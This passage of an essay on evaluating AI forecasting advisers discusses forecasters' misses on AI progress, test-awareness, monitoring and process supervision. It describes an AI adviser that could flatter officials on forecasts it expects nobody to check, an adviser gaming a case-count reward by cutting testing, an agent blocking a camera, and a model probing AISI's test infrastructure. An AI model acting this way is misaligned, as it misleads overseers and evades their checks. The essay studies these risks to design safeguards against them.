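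Higher stakes make a record even less reliable. In 1997 the participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put the chance at 5% over ten years, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had a worse average score on their 10- and 25-year forecasts than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. Both groups put the chance for the next 50 years at about 30%, so knowing who had the better record wouldn't have changed anybody's estimate.

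### Forecasting AI progress

Skilled forecasters have done badly on one new subject, the progress of AI. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

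Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, collects many other misses:

- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.
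- Todd was more optimistic than most of the forecasters on the same panel, and expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

People who study AI closely have made new forecasting errors even after seeing earlier ones. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the best model could complete about half of five-hour tasks. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

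Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would catch up with them. In a February 2026 survey, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems had probably matched them by July, which suggests that 2028 was too late, though AI had not yet beaten them.

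Todd's explanation is that AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. That approach would work well on most political questions, because things usually stay the same or return to normal, but it works badly in a field that keeps accelerating. The forecasters probably applied the method that had earned them good records to a subject where it no longer worked.

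Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem to explain. If 200 forecasts of 5% are well calibrated, about ten of the events should happen, and a critic who looks for misses will find them. Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical proofs also all depend on how fast AI improves, so several surprises in one year may count for little more than a single surprise.

This is a good defence of the 5% forecast alone, but a less convincing one of the whole run of errors. If forecasters' medians were sound, progress should outpace them in about half of all years. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Four separate years in a row would happen by chance one time in sixteen. A fairer test would take every forecast that one panel made on a fixed date and count how many outcomes came in above the median. Todd did something similar with five personal forecasts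 from the panel. Three outcomes fell inside the stated range, and the other two forecasts predicted progress that was too slow, but five forecasts are too few to settle the matter.

Not everyone underestimated AI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted extremely fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real work. By Naam's comparison, benchmark extrapolations of the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time are 33 and 41 times too long, judged against what OpenAI and Google see in their own research. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or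 economic growth.

So a forecaster's record on elections is weak evidence of how well it will forecast benchmarks, and its record on benchmarks may be weak evidence of how well it will forecast jobs. When the agency asks its adviser about something new, such as how AI will change vaccine research, it should start with a batch of questions that settle within months and treat the adviser as untested on the subject until those questions settle.

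### Questions that nobody will check

Unlike an ordinary statistical model, a capable AI system can often tell which of its forecasts somebody will grade. A question about 2036, for example, won't be resolved for years. The system could therefore be accurate when it expects a check and misleading when it doesn't.

A model could learn to do this from its training, without having a secret plan. Developers can reward accuracy only on questions that have settled, which so far has mostly meant short-term ones. On longer-term questions, they might rely on human approval. A model trained in both ways could learn to be accurate on short-term questions but tell people what they want to hear on long-term ones. An official who had already announced the vaccination campaign would then get a hopeful forecast. There seems to be no documented case of an AI forecaster doing this, but it couldn't show up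 in a record made up of questions the forecaster expected someone to grade.

One test is to hide checkable questions among ones that look uncheckable. The agency might ask what a survey would find about parents' trust in the vaccine in some small county, having secretly run that survey already. Suppose that, on questions it thinks nobody will check, the adviser adds 20 percentage points to the chance of whatever officials want to hear. If the true chances are around 50%, about 50 hidden questions would be enough to detect this, by comparing the average forecast with how often the answer was yes. (This assumes the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power.)

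If the adviser recognises half of the hidden questions and answers those honestly, the average distortion halves and the agency needs about 200 questions. If it recognises nine in ten, the agency needs nearly 5,000.

Current models often recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, tools that read the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic does not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The staged situations in audits are probably easier to spot than one more question in a long list of forecasts.

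Watching how the system works is a possible backup. Companies commonly have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading models before release and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, December 2026). A misleading forecast may be especially hard to catch, since it can be a single number with plausible reasons attached.

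The agency can avoid planting questions if it decides what to check after the adviser has answered. It could ask the adviser to forecast parents' trust in each of 200 counties a year from now, then draw 50 counties at random and survey only those. When the adviser answers, nobody knows which counties will be drawn, so it cannot recognise the questions that will be checked. Keeping the survey secret lets the agency learn how the adviser behaves when it expects no check, while announcing it gives the adviser a reason to be honest about all 200. This works for questions that are expensive to check, but not for the 2036 forecast, which nobody can check early.

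### Judging the reasoning or the result

If outcomes arrive too slowly or are too easy to anticipate, the agency could judge how the adviser reaches its answers. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, made the best-known case for this in 2022, under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes". In their approach, people break a task into steps they understand and check each step, instead of training the whole system on its final results. They argued that this suits work whose outcomes aren't available, including long-range forecasts and policy decisions, and gives a system less incentive to game the measure of success.

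The danger of gaming is greatest when an adviser can act as well as forecast. Suppose the measles adviser manages the health budget and earns a reward for low numbers of confirmed cases. Without any change, 1,000 people would catch measles and laboratories would confirm 800 of them. The adviser moves money from testing to clinics. The clinics prevent 100 cases, but the laboratories now confirm only half of the remaining 900. The recorded total falls by 350, from 800 to 450, and the clinics account for only 80 of that drop. Training on this reward would teach the adviser to cut testing, even if it had no concept of cheating.

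Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed a similar effect in a 2025 paper on a training method called MONA. In one simulated world, an agent was supposed to push a single block into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera first and then push in more blocks for extra reward. MONA rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but not for its actual later results. With MONA, obstructing the camera earned nothing because the overseer saw no good reason for it, and the agent pushed in only one block, as intended.

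Real systems sometimes target the measurement process too. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and set off an alert.

The argument for grading by outcomes is that grading the reasoning relies on a person who may judge it badly. Judges carefully scored Nigerian business plans, but their scores didn't predict which firms survived. An AI's explanation can also mislead a judge. In some backtests, the explanations used only information available by a past date, while the forecasts still seemed to draw on later knowledge.

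Process supervision also limits a system to what its overseers can recognise as sensible. This is an accepted limitation of MONA, since an agent trained that way won't discover a good long-term strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Training on outcomes is probably better for an adviser that only makes forecasts and can't affect the CDC's count. But if an adviser controls the testing budget, the risk that it will alter the measurements is a strong reason to judge its actions before the results come in.

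The two approaches also work together, with outcomes used to test the judges:

1. Several judges, human or AI, mark the reasoning behind a few hundred short-range forecasts before the outcomes are known.
2. When the questions settle, the agency checks whose marks went with better scores.
3. It keeps those judges and has them mark the reasoning behind the ten-year forecasts and plans.

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between marks and scores takes about 200 independent forecasts, and detecting one of 0.1 takes nearly 800. If the adviser's rewards come only from the judges, it has less to gain from altering a measurement. Altered results could still lead the agency to keep the wrong judges.

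The agency would still be trusting a record on short-term questions to hold for a long-term one, but the record would now be the judges'. That may be somewhat safer, because judges can look for faults that harm a forecast at any horizon, such as ignoring past frequencies or counting the same evidence twice. The agency can test this within a few years by including questions that take one, two and three years to settle. If the correlation between the judges' marks and the forecasts' eventual scores drops from 0.3 at three months to 0.1 at two years, the agency shouldn't expect much from the same judges at ten years.
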